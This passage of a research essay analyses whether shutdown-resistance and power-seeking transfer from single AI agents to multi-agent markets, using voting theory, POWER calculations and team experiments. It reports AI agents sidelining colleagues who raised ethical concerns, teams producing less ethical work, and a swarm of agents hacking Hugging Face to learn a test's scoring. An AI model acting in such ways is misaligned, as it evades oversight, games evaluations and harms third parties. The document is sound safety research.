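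Supporters of contracts reply that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Suppose there is only an even chance that A+ will follow B. The group then has to compare A with a lottery between B and A+. It might seem obliged to take the lottery, since the result is sometimes better than A and never worse. But "never worse" here includes cases in which the group has no preference, and a rule that treats those cases as harmless leads in a circle. Let B+ be a better version of B, and let A− and B− be worse versions of A and B. By this rule,

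- B beats a lottery between B− and A+
- that lottery beats A
- A beats a lottery between A− and B+
- that lottery beats B.

The critic can therefore reject the rule. Without it, staying at A is not clearly a mistake, so the group has no clear reason to complete its preferences.

This is a good defence of a single agent with incomplete preferences, but a market can't adopt the far-sighted rule as easily. B is the search agent's favourite, so once the market has moved from A to B, the search agent will veto the move to A+. The coding agent can foresee this and will refuse to leave A. The market can reach A+ only if the search agent gives up its veto in advance, which requires a contract. But the contract can be limited to that one promise, and the critic is right that it need not give the market complete preferences.

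### Whose weights does the contract use?

A group caught in a majority cycle fails step 2, and so does the pair of agents whose purchases contradict each other, if we look only at their totals. Other markets satisfy it only while the distribution of wealth stays fixed, and groups that bargain only while their bargaining weights stay fixed. A contract can remove vetoes and fill gaps in a group's preferences, but it doesn't automatically keep the bargaining weights fixed.

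Suppose the market does A unless both agents agree to change. The coding agent values A, B and "off" at 10, 5 and 0, and the search agent values them at 0, 5 and 10. The coding agent already has what it wants, so it won't sign any contract that could lead to another outcome. If we swap A and "off" in both utility functions, the search agent refuses to sign instead, and the market still does A. Each choice maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, but all the weight has moved from the coding agent to the search agent. An optimiser with fixed weights that chose A before the swap would choose "off" after it.

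The weights would stay fixed if every agent, whatever its goals, had to accept them by contract when it joined the market. If the agents also held the same beliefs and someone enforced the contract, the market would maximise one fixed weighted sum of their utilities. This would satisfy step 2, and the power-seeking theorems would apply wherever their other conditions hold. Such a contract is hard to arrange among thousands of agents from different suppliers, but the company that hosts the market could write one into its terms of use. It might well do so for efficiency, which would turn the market into a centralised optimiser.

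## Deriving the tendency without a centralised optimiser

A market without such a contract may still tend to stay on, even if it doesn't resemble an optimiser. Theorem 3.6 requires only a retargetable procedure, which doesn't have to be an agent. A procedure is retargetable if its choice moves from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger when we permute its targeting parameter. In its analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* attributes retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained player.

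We can look at a group in the same way. Its rule is the whole process (votes, trades, arguments) that turns the members' preferences into an outcome. If that rule passes the test, we don't need steps 2 and 3 of the transfer argument.

### Rules that treat all outcomes alike

A rule is neutral if relabelling the outcomes in every member's preferences relabels the group's choice in the same way. Majority voting between two options is neutral when there are no ties, because reversing every vote reverses the result. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, defines neutrality for rules that make a definite choice. To allow for chance, let q(x | θ) be the probability that a group with preferences θ ends up with outcome x. The rule is neutral if

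q(φ(x) | φ·θ) = q(x | θ)

for every outcome x, every list of preferences θ and every relabelling φ. Turner and Tadepalli use the same property for single decision-makers, under the name "invariance under joint permutation".

If a group's rule is neutral, then each outcome is equally likely on average over all relabellings of the members' preferences. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any two outcomes x and y, and a relabelling τ that turns x into y.
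2. By neutrality, x is as likely under φ·θ as y is under τφ·θ, whatever φ is.
3. As φ runs through all the relabellings, τφ also runs through all of them, once each. The total probability of x is therefore the same as that of y.
4. The probabilities add up to 1 under each relabelling, so if there are d outcomes, each has an average probability of 1/d.

A set with twice as many outcomes therefore receives twice the total probability. If there is one way to be off and three ways to stay on, a neutral group stays on 75% of the time on average. With 999 ways to stay on, the figure is 99.9%. The proof doesn't require the members to want the same thing, or the group to have an objective or choose well.

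Neutrality is a weak condition. Even the random dictator rule from the pollution simulation meets it, because relabelling the outcomes in all the members' preferences also relabels each possible dictator's favourite. The single-agent model predicted this rule's results badly, so a group can fit such a model poorly and still have the full tendency to stay on.

This result averages probabilities, whereas theorem 3.6 counts the arrangements in an orbit that favour each set, so the two can give different impressions. Suppose two members have different favourites among "off", A and B, and a coin toss decides which of them is dictator. Relabelling the options gives six arrangements. In four of them, one member's favourite is "off", so the group is equally likely to switch off or stay on. In the other two, it certainly stays on. Two arrangements therefore favour staying on and none favour switching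 off, but averaged over all six, the group switches off a third of the time.

Neutrality also implies the count. Suppose there is one way to be off and n ways to stay on, and the group favours "off" at θ, meaning "off" has a probability above one half. If we swap "off" with any other outcome in the members' preferences, that outcome gets the probability above one half, so the group favours staying on. Two different swaps can't produce the same list of preferences, even from different starting lists, because two outcomes can't both have a probability above one half. So if the members could have the relabelled preferences, the conditions of theorem 3.6 hold and the group has the n-to-1 tendency. A similar argument works when the smaller set has several outcomes and the larger set contains n separate sets of the same size.

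Neutrality is sufficient but not necessary. A group with a bias towards staying on isn't neutral, but the bias only strengthens the tendency.

### Breaking ties

Xia gives a short proof that, even with two agents and two options, no rule can treat all outcomes alike, treat all agents alike and always make a definite choice, though a market's designers might naturally want all three. Suppose one agent votes for "run" and the other for "off", and the rule picks "run". If we swap the labels in both agents' preferences, a rule that treats the outcomes alike must pick "off". But the swap only changes which agent cast which vote, so a rule that treats the agents alike must still pick "run".

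Designers therefore have to give something up, and their choice affects the tendency. They could toss a coin, or they could give one agent a casting vote, which treats the agents unequally but keeps the rule neutral. They could also write "if in doubt, switch off", which breaks neutrality. If the two agents disagree, the switch-off rule turns the market off under both possible labellings, whereas a casting vote turns it off under one.

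In a large group, a default used only for ties hardly matters. If 100 agents vote at random between running and "off", they tie about 8% of the time, so resolving ties in favour of "off" raises its chances from 50% to 54%. With 10,000 agents, its chances rise only to 50.4%. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves a related result for scoring rules, which give each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. If a fixed order or a fixed voter breaks the ties, the probability that the rule treats voters or options unequally falls no faster than 1/√n with n voters.

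A compromise is not always needed. Xia cites a result by Hervé Moulin that a definite rule can treat all agents alike and all options alike unless the number of options is a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of agents. The committee from the first section has three agents and four outcomes. Four is not a multiple of three, so the committee could have used such a rule instead of switching off whenever its members disagreed.

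Such a rule can behave strangely, however. Suppose the three agents rank the outcomes as follows:

- A, B, C, off
- B, C, A, off
- C, A, B, off.

Replacing A with B, B with C, and C with A produces the same three rankings in a different order. A definite rule that treats agents and outcomes alike must therefore choose an outcome that this relabelling leaves unchanged. The only such outcome is "off", which all three agents like least. Yet over all 24 relabellings of the four outcomes, "off" wins exactly a quarter of the time.

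### Vetoes depend on what happens without agreement

A default has far more influence if any one member can keep it in place. Suppose the market is off and starts only if all n members prefer the same alternative, A or B, to "off". Each member ranks the three outcomes at random.

All n members prefer A to "off" with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and the same goes for B. They prefer both with probability (1/3)ⁿ, because each member must then rank "off" last. Adding the first two probabilities counts this last case twice, so the market starts running with probability

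2(1/2)ⁿ − (1/3)ⁿ.

The probability of staying on is 67% for one member, 39% for two, 21% for three and 6% for five. Adding a second member is enough to reverse the tendency to stay on, although each member would choose to stay on two times in three if it decided alone.

These figures are averages over different degrees of conflict. If two members have identical rankings, the market starts under four of the six relabellings, as it would with a single optimiser. If their rankings are exactly opposed, it starts under none of the six, because under every relabelling some member prefers "off" to A and some member prefers "off" to B.

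Now suppose that the market is already doing A and will do B or switch off only if all the members agree. The calculation is the same, but the default is now A instead of "off". If the members are as likely to agree on "off" as on B, half of the departures from A end in "off". With five members, the market switches off only 3% of the time, because any member can now veto switching off.

When "off" is the default, the market is also more likely to run if there are more ways of running it. We can calculate the chance that it runs with k alternatives by taking the members one at a time. The first member ranks some number of alternatives above "off", with every number from 0 to k equally likely. Only those alternatives can still win, so we repeat the calculation for the remaining members with only those alternatives. The table gives the results.

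| Members | Off by default, 2 ways to run | Off by default, 999 ways to run | Doing A by default, 2 ways to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | 39% | 99.3% | 81% |
| 3 | 21% | 97.1% | 89% |
| 5 | 6% | 84.3% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 23.5% | 99.9% |

The company shouldn't assume that an "off" default will hold just because several agents have to agree to change it. With 999 ways to run, five agents will usually find one they all prefer to "off", provided they care about the differences between those ways.

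Less demanding rules can also protect a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that requiring a supermajority to overturn a default violates neutrality, but that this may be justified, as when a jury presumes a defendant innocent. If running the market requires two-thirds of the votes and agents vote at random, nine agents will run it 25% of the time and 100 agents only about 0.04% of the time. A presumption in favour of shutdown might be a sensible safety rule, but if running is the default, a supermajority requirement protects running instead.

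Governments have run into the same problem. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that theorists who favoured unanimity had neglected what happens when members fail to agree. When states first negotiate a common policy, each can act alone if the talks fail. Once the policy exists and nobody can leave, it stays in place unless all the members agree to change it, so a single member that still likes it can block any change.

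Scharpf's main European example is the common agricultural policy, under which the European Community bought surplus food at high guaranteed prices. Subsidies under the policy rose from just over 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Reform became possible partly because the Community needed more tax revenue, and raising it also required unanimous consent. Britain and West Germany, which both paid in more than they received, could therefore veto the new revenue to press for lower costs. In 1984 the members accepted milk quotas, although Scharpf considered these fairly permissive. A company could similarly require unanimous consent for its market to continue, by giving the market a licence that expires unless all the agents renew it. An agent that preferred "off" could then end the market by refusing to renew, whereas under a permanent licence it would need everyone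 else's agreement.

### Roles, skills and choices that nobody can undo

A group without a formal default can still favour some outcomes over others. Suppose three agents vote by majority on whether to switch off, but "off" also requires the consent of the one that manages the servers. If they all vote at random, "off" wins three times in eight instead of half the time. The rule favours staying on because the manager's extra power is only to block "off". A dictator who can choose any outcome has more power than the manager, but that rule is still neutral between outcomes.

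Limited competence has a similar effect. Suppose there are nine ways to stay on, but the group can bring about only m of them. It can also switch off, and it chooses neutrally among the outcomes it can reach. Averaged over all relabellings, it switches off with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 100% if it can bring about none of the nine, 50% if it can bring about one, and 10% if it can bring about all nine. The market could therefore become harder to switch off as its agents learn to work together.

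A rule that is neutral in each decision can also favour one outcome when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose three members have different favourites among "off", A and B, and every day the group draws a new dictator at random. A market doing A today can do B tomorrow, but a market that is off stays off. Under every relabelling of the options, one of the three members wants the market off, so the chance that it is still on after ten days is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. If the group instead kept the first dictator it drew, the chance would be two in three on average.

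The opposite can happen if any one member can keep the market going, for example by holding a backup. A fair vote at each step therefore isn't enough for the neutrality result to apply, and we have to examine the rule that links the members' preferences to the final outcome.

### Do the goals of real groups vary like this?

The main objection to the single-agent theorems, that nobody chooses goals by rearranging them at random, also applies to this derivation. Groups add a further difficulty. Relabelling everyone's outcomes together preserves their alliances and rivalries, but in real groups agents may change their goals separately, and their alliances may change too.

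The proof allows each member's preferences to change separately, because it works for any distribution of preferences that favours no particular outcome, including one in which each member ranks the outcomes independently and at random. This is why the two ways of counting can't give very different answers for a neutral rule, although they gave 75% and 5% for the committee.

The proof also works with a smaller collection of permissible relabellings that can turn any outcome into any other, such as moving every label one place along a circle.

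Self-interested agents may fail even this weaker requirement. Suppose a search agent and a coding agent each want to be rich, and both rank "off" last. The outcomes "the search agent gets rich" and "the coding agent gets rich" are symmetric, because we can swap them if we also swap the agents. But no such swap turns "off" into an outcome in which one of them gets rich. If the rule treats all agents alike and all outcomes alike, we can infer that the two agents are equally likely to get rich, but we can't infer anything about shutdown. We might still expect this market to stay on, but only because we know that its members dislike being off.

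A small shared preference can also matter far more in a group than in one agent. Suppose training gives each of 101 agents a 60% chance of preferring "off" to running, independently of the others. A single agent would choose "off" 60% of the time, but a majority vote of all 101 would do so about 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem rests on the same calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if each juror is more likely than not to be right and the jurors judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Majority voting is neutral between the options, so the bias comes from the agents' slightly lopsided preferences, which the vote amplifies.

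This could help the company, which might only need to give each agent a mild preference for accepting shutdown to get a market that almost always accepts it. But the market would amplify a mild preference for staying on just as much. Copies of one model are also unlikely to choose independently, and if they all make the same choice, 101 copies are no more predictable than one.

Given this objection, neutrality is a good guide only for someone who knows how the group decides but has no idea what its members want. The company hosting the market should know more than that, and it should usually give more weight to evidence about what the agents want than to the number of ways to stay on.

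### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

Competition can produce a tendency to stay on without any assumption about how goals vary. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) discusses such tendencies in robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to continue whichever agents carry out their steps. Critch's simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

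Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the term covers cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain major decisions better than particular agents do.

Critch's main example is a fictional "production web" of automated companies. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another, but in both, those that automate less fall behind. The companies come to trade mostly with one another, and people lose the ability to stop them. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop by eliminating slower producers, whichever companies they are.

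A process is agnostic about agents if it continues as before when we exchange the agents. This is different from being neutral about outcomes, which means that if we exchange the outcomes, the choice changes to match. The production web is agnostic about agents but strongly favours production, whatever its members would prefer. If such a process never leads to "off", theorem 3.6 covers it trivially, because no goals favour "off" and there is nothing to retarget. So the theorem doesn't explain why the process stays on.

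Selection can explain the tendency. Suppose that some agents in the market refuse all downtime, while the rest accept pauses for inspection. If customers prefer suppliers that are always available, the ratio of agents that refuse downtime to those that accept it might grow by 10% a month. The agents that refuse would then go from 1% of the market to half of it in about four years. No agent has to change its goals or want the market as a whole to survive.

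Critch supports his account with scenarios rather than a formal model or data, and critics have questioned how the harm would arise. They say that competition may explain why companies keep producing, but that a company whose AI serves its owners could compete just as hard and still use the proceeds as its owners wish. Defenders reply that boards would drop time-consuming checks on their automated managers to keep up with rivals, even though every board would prefer that they all kept the checks. This disagreement is about whether people would still benefit from the production web, and it matters less to a company that wants to shut down its market, because both sides accept that competition keeps production going.

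Critch doesn't want to treat these processes as agents, and he recommends both giving the individual agents better preferences and reducing the competitive pressure between them. The second looks more promising in the downtime example. If only a few agents were trained to accept pauses, they would just lose customers, but if the company required every agent to pause for inspection, refusing would no longer be an advantage. It may be almost impossible to redirect the market by changing its members' goals, yet the market may still respond quickly when its customers or host change what they reward.

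## What experiments with several agents have measured

Researchers can find that agents seek power without learning whether the group they belong to does. If the coding agent in the market takes over servers that the search agent was using, it gains power over another member. If it becomes so useful that customers would protest at its removal, it gains power over outsiders, including the company that hosts the market. Neither change necessarily makes the whole market harder to switch off, which is what the transfer argument is about. Most experiments so far have measured the power that members have over one another.

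### POWER when others are acting too

When there are other agents, an agent's POWER (the average future reward it could get if we did not yet know its goal) also depends on what they do. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Alexander Turner supervised, handles this by holding the other players' strategies fixed. Each player draws a goal at random, and then all players act at the same time. Player i's POWER is

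the average over its possible goals of [the highest expected reward that any of its actions would bring, given the others' strategies].

A player doesn't have to choose its best action to have this POWER. The definition counts what it could get by doing so.

The main result covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWERs then add up to at least c, because POWER measures what a player could get, which is at least what it actually gets. They add up to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

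For example, suppose two agents each choose the east host or the west host. The first agent earns 1 if they choose the same host, and the second earns 1 if they choose different ones. If both always choose east, the first agent has a POWER of 1. The second earns nothing but could earn 1 by switching to west, so its POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both toss a fair coin, neither can expect more than 1/2 whichever host it chooses, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

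Total POWER therefore falls as players stop making mistakes that others could exploit. Stavrianos suggests a broader principle of "power-scarcity", under which one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. One reader thought the theorem was obvious, but Turner replied that he had at first expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players' strategies.

The theorem bears on step 2 of the transfer argument, the claim that the group behaves like a centralised optimiser. In a constant-sum game, the members' rewards add up to the same total in every outcome. An optimiser of that total would be indifferent between all outcomes, so it would have no power-seeking tendency that could carry over to the group.

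At the other extreme, all the players have the same rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total POWER is then as high as if each player could choose everyone's actions. This is true if the players find the best joint action, but not at every equilibrium. In the pair that keeps going right for a reward of 1, each agent has a POWER of 1 because it can't get more while the other goes right. If either agent could choose both actions, its POWER would be 2.

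### Two agents in a maze

These games are played in a single round, so the players have no future options to protect. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents that move around a grid over many steps. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions.
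2. Find the human agent's best policy while the AI agent moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI agent's best response to it.
4. Calculate the future reward that each agent collects from every combination of starting positions.

Averaging over many pairs of reward functions gives each agent's POWER at each combination of positions. The human agent's policy stays fixed because, if both agents adapted to each other, there could be several equilibria with different values of POWER. This favours the AI agent, whose POWER measures the most it can get, while the human agent's POWER measures what it gets from a policy it learned before the AI agent was competent.

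The researchers varied how closely the agents' goals agreed by giving both agents the same reward function with probability β and independent ones otherwise. This makes β the correlation between their rewards. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all combinations of positions.

On a 3 × 3 grid, agents with identical goals had perfectly correlated POWER because they always receive the same rewards. Agents with independent goals had a correlation of about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation rose to zero only when the goals overlapped somewhat, with β at about 0.2.

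The conflict comes partly from how the experiment assigns rewards. The agents could pass through each other and neither could block the other's path, but each agent's reward depended on where *both* of them were. If the human agent's favourite outcome has the AI agent in a corner, an AI agent with other goals will probably go somewhere else, and it can do so more easily from the centre of the grid. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, its POWER would not have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been zero.

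Harris and simonsdsuo repeated the calculation for independent goals in a 7 × 7 maze with 31 open cells. They varied how much the agents valued future rewards and whether both agents could be in the same cell.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict milder because both agents lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so both had reason to keep apart. For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI agent had the most POWER when it was two steps from being able to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly at discount rates above 0.9.

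An agent at the mouth of the corridor gives up some of its own freedom of movement to restrict the other's. Harris told a reader that the AI agent preferred to keep its own options open but valued being able to trap the other agent.

The maze is evidence against step 2 for agents with unrelated goals. A centralised optimiser has one POWER value for each state, whereas these two agents disagree about which states are good. But the correlation doesn't show whether the pair would resist an outsider who tried to switch both off, because neither grid has an "off" state. If one did, both agents would have low POWER there, and even rivals could have a common interest in avoiding it.

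### Effort spent on rivals

Rivalry inside a group can use up effort that a centralised optimiser would direct outward. Suppose n agents compete for a contract that is worth as much to each of them as 100 hours of computing time. An agent's chance of winning equals its share of the hours that all the agents spend competing. It can instead spend its hours copying its data to other hosts, where each hour of copying is worth one hour to it. If it spends x hours competing and the others spend y in total, its net gain from competing is

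100x/(x + y) − x,

which is highest when 100y = (x + y)². If all the agents spend the same amount, each spends 100(n − 1)/n² hours. Two agents spend 25 hours each, or 50 in total. Ten agents spend 9 hours each, or 90 in total. A centralised optimiser that controlled all of them would get the contract whichever agent won it, so it would spend no time competing and use all those hours for copying.

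A market of rivals may therefore resist shutdown less than its total resources suggest. But rivalry could also make the market harder to shut down, for example when an agent rents extra servers in another country to win a contract. Which effect is larger depends on whether what helps an agent beat its rivals also helps the market survive.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which every member seeks power for itself. They measured power as empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results has an empowerment of three bits. In a group, the other agents' actions add noise that reduces an agent's empowerment.

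In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright and pull the weaker agent's pendulum out of position. When the agents were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. When the stronger agent worked to increase the weaker one's empowerment instead of its own, the weaker agent got its pendulum upright in many cases where it could not have done so alone.

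The other simulation is a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. Under this rule alone, they soon all move in the same direction, and their average empowerment falls because each has less control over its own heading. When Shah and colleagues let each agent steer to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams going in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

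The members of this flock had more power when the group was less united. This counts against inferring step 4 directly from the fact that every member seeks power. The simulations aren't evidence that power-seeking arises from other goals, because Shah and colleagues made it the agents' only goal.

### Teams of language models

Experiments with language models are closer to the kind of market this question is about. They mostly compare a team of agents to a single agent running on the same model, rather than measuring POWER.

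Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behaviour (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Ten of the tasks are to write a consultancy proposal, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits, and are based on cases in which US federal agencies penalised companies. The other two are to write software. One program recommends news articles, and misinformation attracts the most views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment is expensive.

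The consultancy teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. For a fair comparison, the single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion between them. Another language model marked the proposals for business value and for ethics, using the published principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. The two programs could be assessed without a judge, by running them and measuring how much misinformation one recommended and how many sepsis cases the other missed.

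The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns of results are for Claude Opus 4.1 and the last is for its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

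Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than teams did, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But the difference in refusals explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams on these tasks for Opus 4.1. Human raters who marked 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical. Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

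Two patterns in the logs may explain why teams differed. Managers split each task into parts, and an agent that was only making financial projections tended not to consider who might be harmed. When one agent refused to take part or raised an ethical concern, the others often stopped emailing it and carried on, which left it without a veto. Shen and colleagues did not test shutdown, but if agents also carried on without those that agreed to shut down, the market might continue even though many of its members were willing to stop.

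These findings bear only indirectly on step 2. They show that a team can behave differently from one of its members working alone, but that doesn't make the team less like an optimiser. A team that ignores ethical concerns and scores higher on the business goal could be closer to an optimiser of that goal than the single agent was. To find out, we would need to change the goal and see whether the team's choices changed to match.

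One part of the study comes close to swapping the values of two outcomes. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and told some of the members to ignore ethics. Organisations with more members who had not been told this scored higher on ethics and lower on business. The groups therefore responded to their members' instructions, but varying those instructions is a much smaller change than a swap.

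### Who looks after the whole?

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. They tested five Claude models on the same kinds of task. In the two software tasks, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

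With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from the same team's results on another task.

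Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. A group chat helped some teams but not others. The most reliable remedy had two parts:

- The manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system.
- One coder became responsible for the system's safety and could change any file, whoever had written it.

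The document made the team aware of the system-level goal, and the safety lead had the authority to pursue it. Together they made teams about as safe as the single agent again in most cases, although Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short in the news task.

Without a safety lead, agents often kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or to fix a problem they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points over teams. This fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

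That is a large drop, but the evidence has weaknesses. Another Claude model read the transcripts to decide whether agents had done these things, and it knew how each program had performed, which could have biased its judgements. It had to support each positive judgement with a quotation, which should limit this bias. In the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

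For step 2, this suggests that shared instructions are not enough to make a team act like one agent. A shutdown notice might affect every agent in the market without any of them being responsible for responding to it. The agents could then fail to protect the market for the same reason that the sepsis teams failed to protect patients.

The remedy, a safety lead with authority over the whole system, makes the team better at pursuing goals that no single member's task includes. The company wants this if the lead's goals are good. But a lead who wanted to keep the market running would have the same authority, and the market would be more like a centralised optimiser than it was before.

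### Acting together

An incident in July 2026 shows that many agents can act together outside their instructions. A swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated to hack another company, Hugging Face. Anderson lists the hack among the year's most prominent AI safety incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test they were taking would be scored.

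The incident is relevant to step 2 because so many agents pursued the same end. It resembles instrumental convergence in that information about scoring would help with many goals. But it is one event under one set of goals, so we can't infer from it how the agents would have behaved with different goals, or whether they would have resisted being switched off.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game to test whether a group of agents is integrated or its members just act side by side. Ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether their total was too high or too low.

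A group does badly in this game if all its agents respond in the same way. Suppose the target is 55 and everyone says 5. The total is 50, which is too low. If everyone then says 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and the group can go back and forth forever. The group succeeds if half the agents change their number and half don't, but nobody can tell them which half they are in.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

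One test measures how well the group's current total predicts its next total, then subtracts how well each agent's own number predicts it. A positive result means the group's behaviour contains a pattern we can't find by looking at the agents one at a time. Another test measures how well three agents' numbers jointly predict how far the group will be from the target. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data to rule out coincidence.

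The first test gave positive results on average under all three prompts, but its evidence about any particular group is weak. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on their own, about as many as would by chance, so the positive result depends on combining the groups. The test with three agents found no joint predictive information under the first two prompts, but strong evidence of it when agents were told to think about each other. However, the groups' overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

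Riedl's tests can help with step 2 by identifying groups too loosely connected to coordinate a plan, but they don't test whether a group would choose differently if its goals were rearranged. The committee of three that needs unanimity to stay on is integrated in a similar sense, because the outcome always depends on the three members' favourites together and no single favourite settles it. It would still often fail a test that rearranged its goals. A random dictator would pass that test without any coordination between members.

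### Rearranging a group's goals

None of these experiments rearranged a group's goals and counted how often the group kept its options open, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Harris and simonsdsuo came closest. They drew rewards without favouring any state, but they recorded the agents' expected reward rather than which options the agents kept.

A direct test could use five agents and four final outcomes ("off", A, B and C). The group receives a shutdown notice and has a few rounds to respond. It can let the notice take effect, or stay on and choose later between A, B and C. Each agent assigns the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four outcomes, in an order that can differ between agents.

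There are 24 ways to relabel four outcomes. The researchers would apply each relabelling to all the agents' values at once and run the group 20 times per relabelling, for 480 runs in total. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the group's average probability of staying on would be at most 2.3 percentage points.

The control is a single agent that runs on the same model or learning algorithm as the five agents. It has their combined information and computing time, and its goal is to maximise the sum of their values. If one outcome has the highest sum, a perfect optimiser of that sum would switch off under 6 of the 24 relabellings and stay on under the other 18 (75%).

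If the group also stayed on 75% of the time, that would not be enough to confirm the transfer argument, because a group that picked outcomes at random would do the same. The researchers would have to compare the group's choice with the control's under each relabelling. If their choices usually matched, that would support step 2. If they didn't match but the group still stayed on about 75% of the time, the tendency would have some other cause, such as a neutral voting rule.

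The clearest evidence against the transfer would be a control that stays on under about 18 relabellings and a group that stays on under far fewer. If the group favours "off" under more than 6 relabellings, it has lost the 3-to-1 tendency. If that number exceeds 12, it has lost even the weakest form of the tendency. If the control itself stayed on under far fewer than 18, that would instead suggest that step 1 fails in this environment, leaving nothing to transfer.

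Two versions of the test would be worth running: one in which the group shuts down unless the agents act together to prevent it, and one in which it stays on unless they act together to shut it down. The control should choose the same outcomes in both, as long as it can carry out either plan. If the group is usually off in the first version and on in the second, the outcome depends much more on the default than on the members' goals.

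The researchers could then give one agent the authority to act for the group, as the safety lead had in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. If the group's choices moved closer to the control's, lack of coordination would have been part of the problem. They could also start with agents that have identical values and gradually make those values conflict, to find out how much conflict there can be before the group's choices stop matching the control's.

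If the agents were language models, telling one that it values "off" at 10 would test how well it follows instructions, and it may act differently on a goal learnt in training. The word "off" may also affect its choice, especially if its developer trained it to accept shutdown. Some runs should use a neutral label for the same outcome, and the control should have the same labels as the group.

Agents that learn from rewards in a maze avoid these difficulties, because the experimenter sets their rewards directly. The tools for running the permutation test on such agents may already exist. *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, the series that includes the maze experiments, also has an instalment on POWERplay, an open-source toolchain for studying power-seeking. When a reader asked about agents with limited lifetimes, Harris replied that adding a "death" state that an agent can never leave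 would be relatively easy. The permutation test would need a similar state for the whole group and a way for the agents to avoid it.
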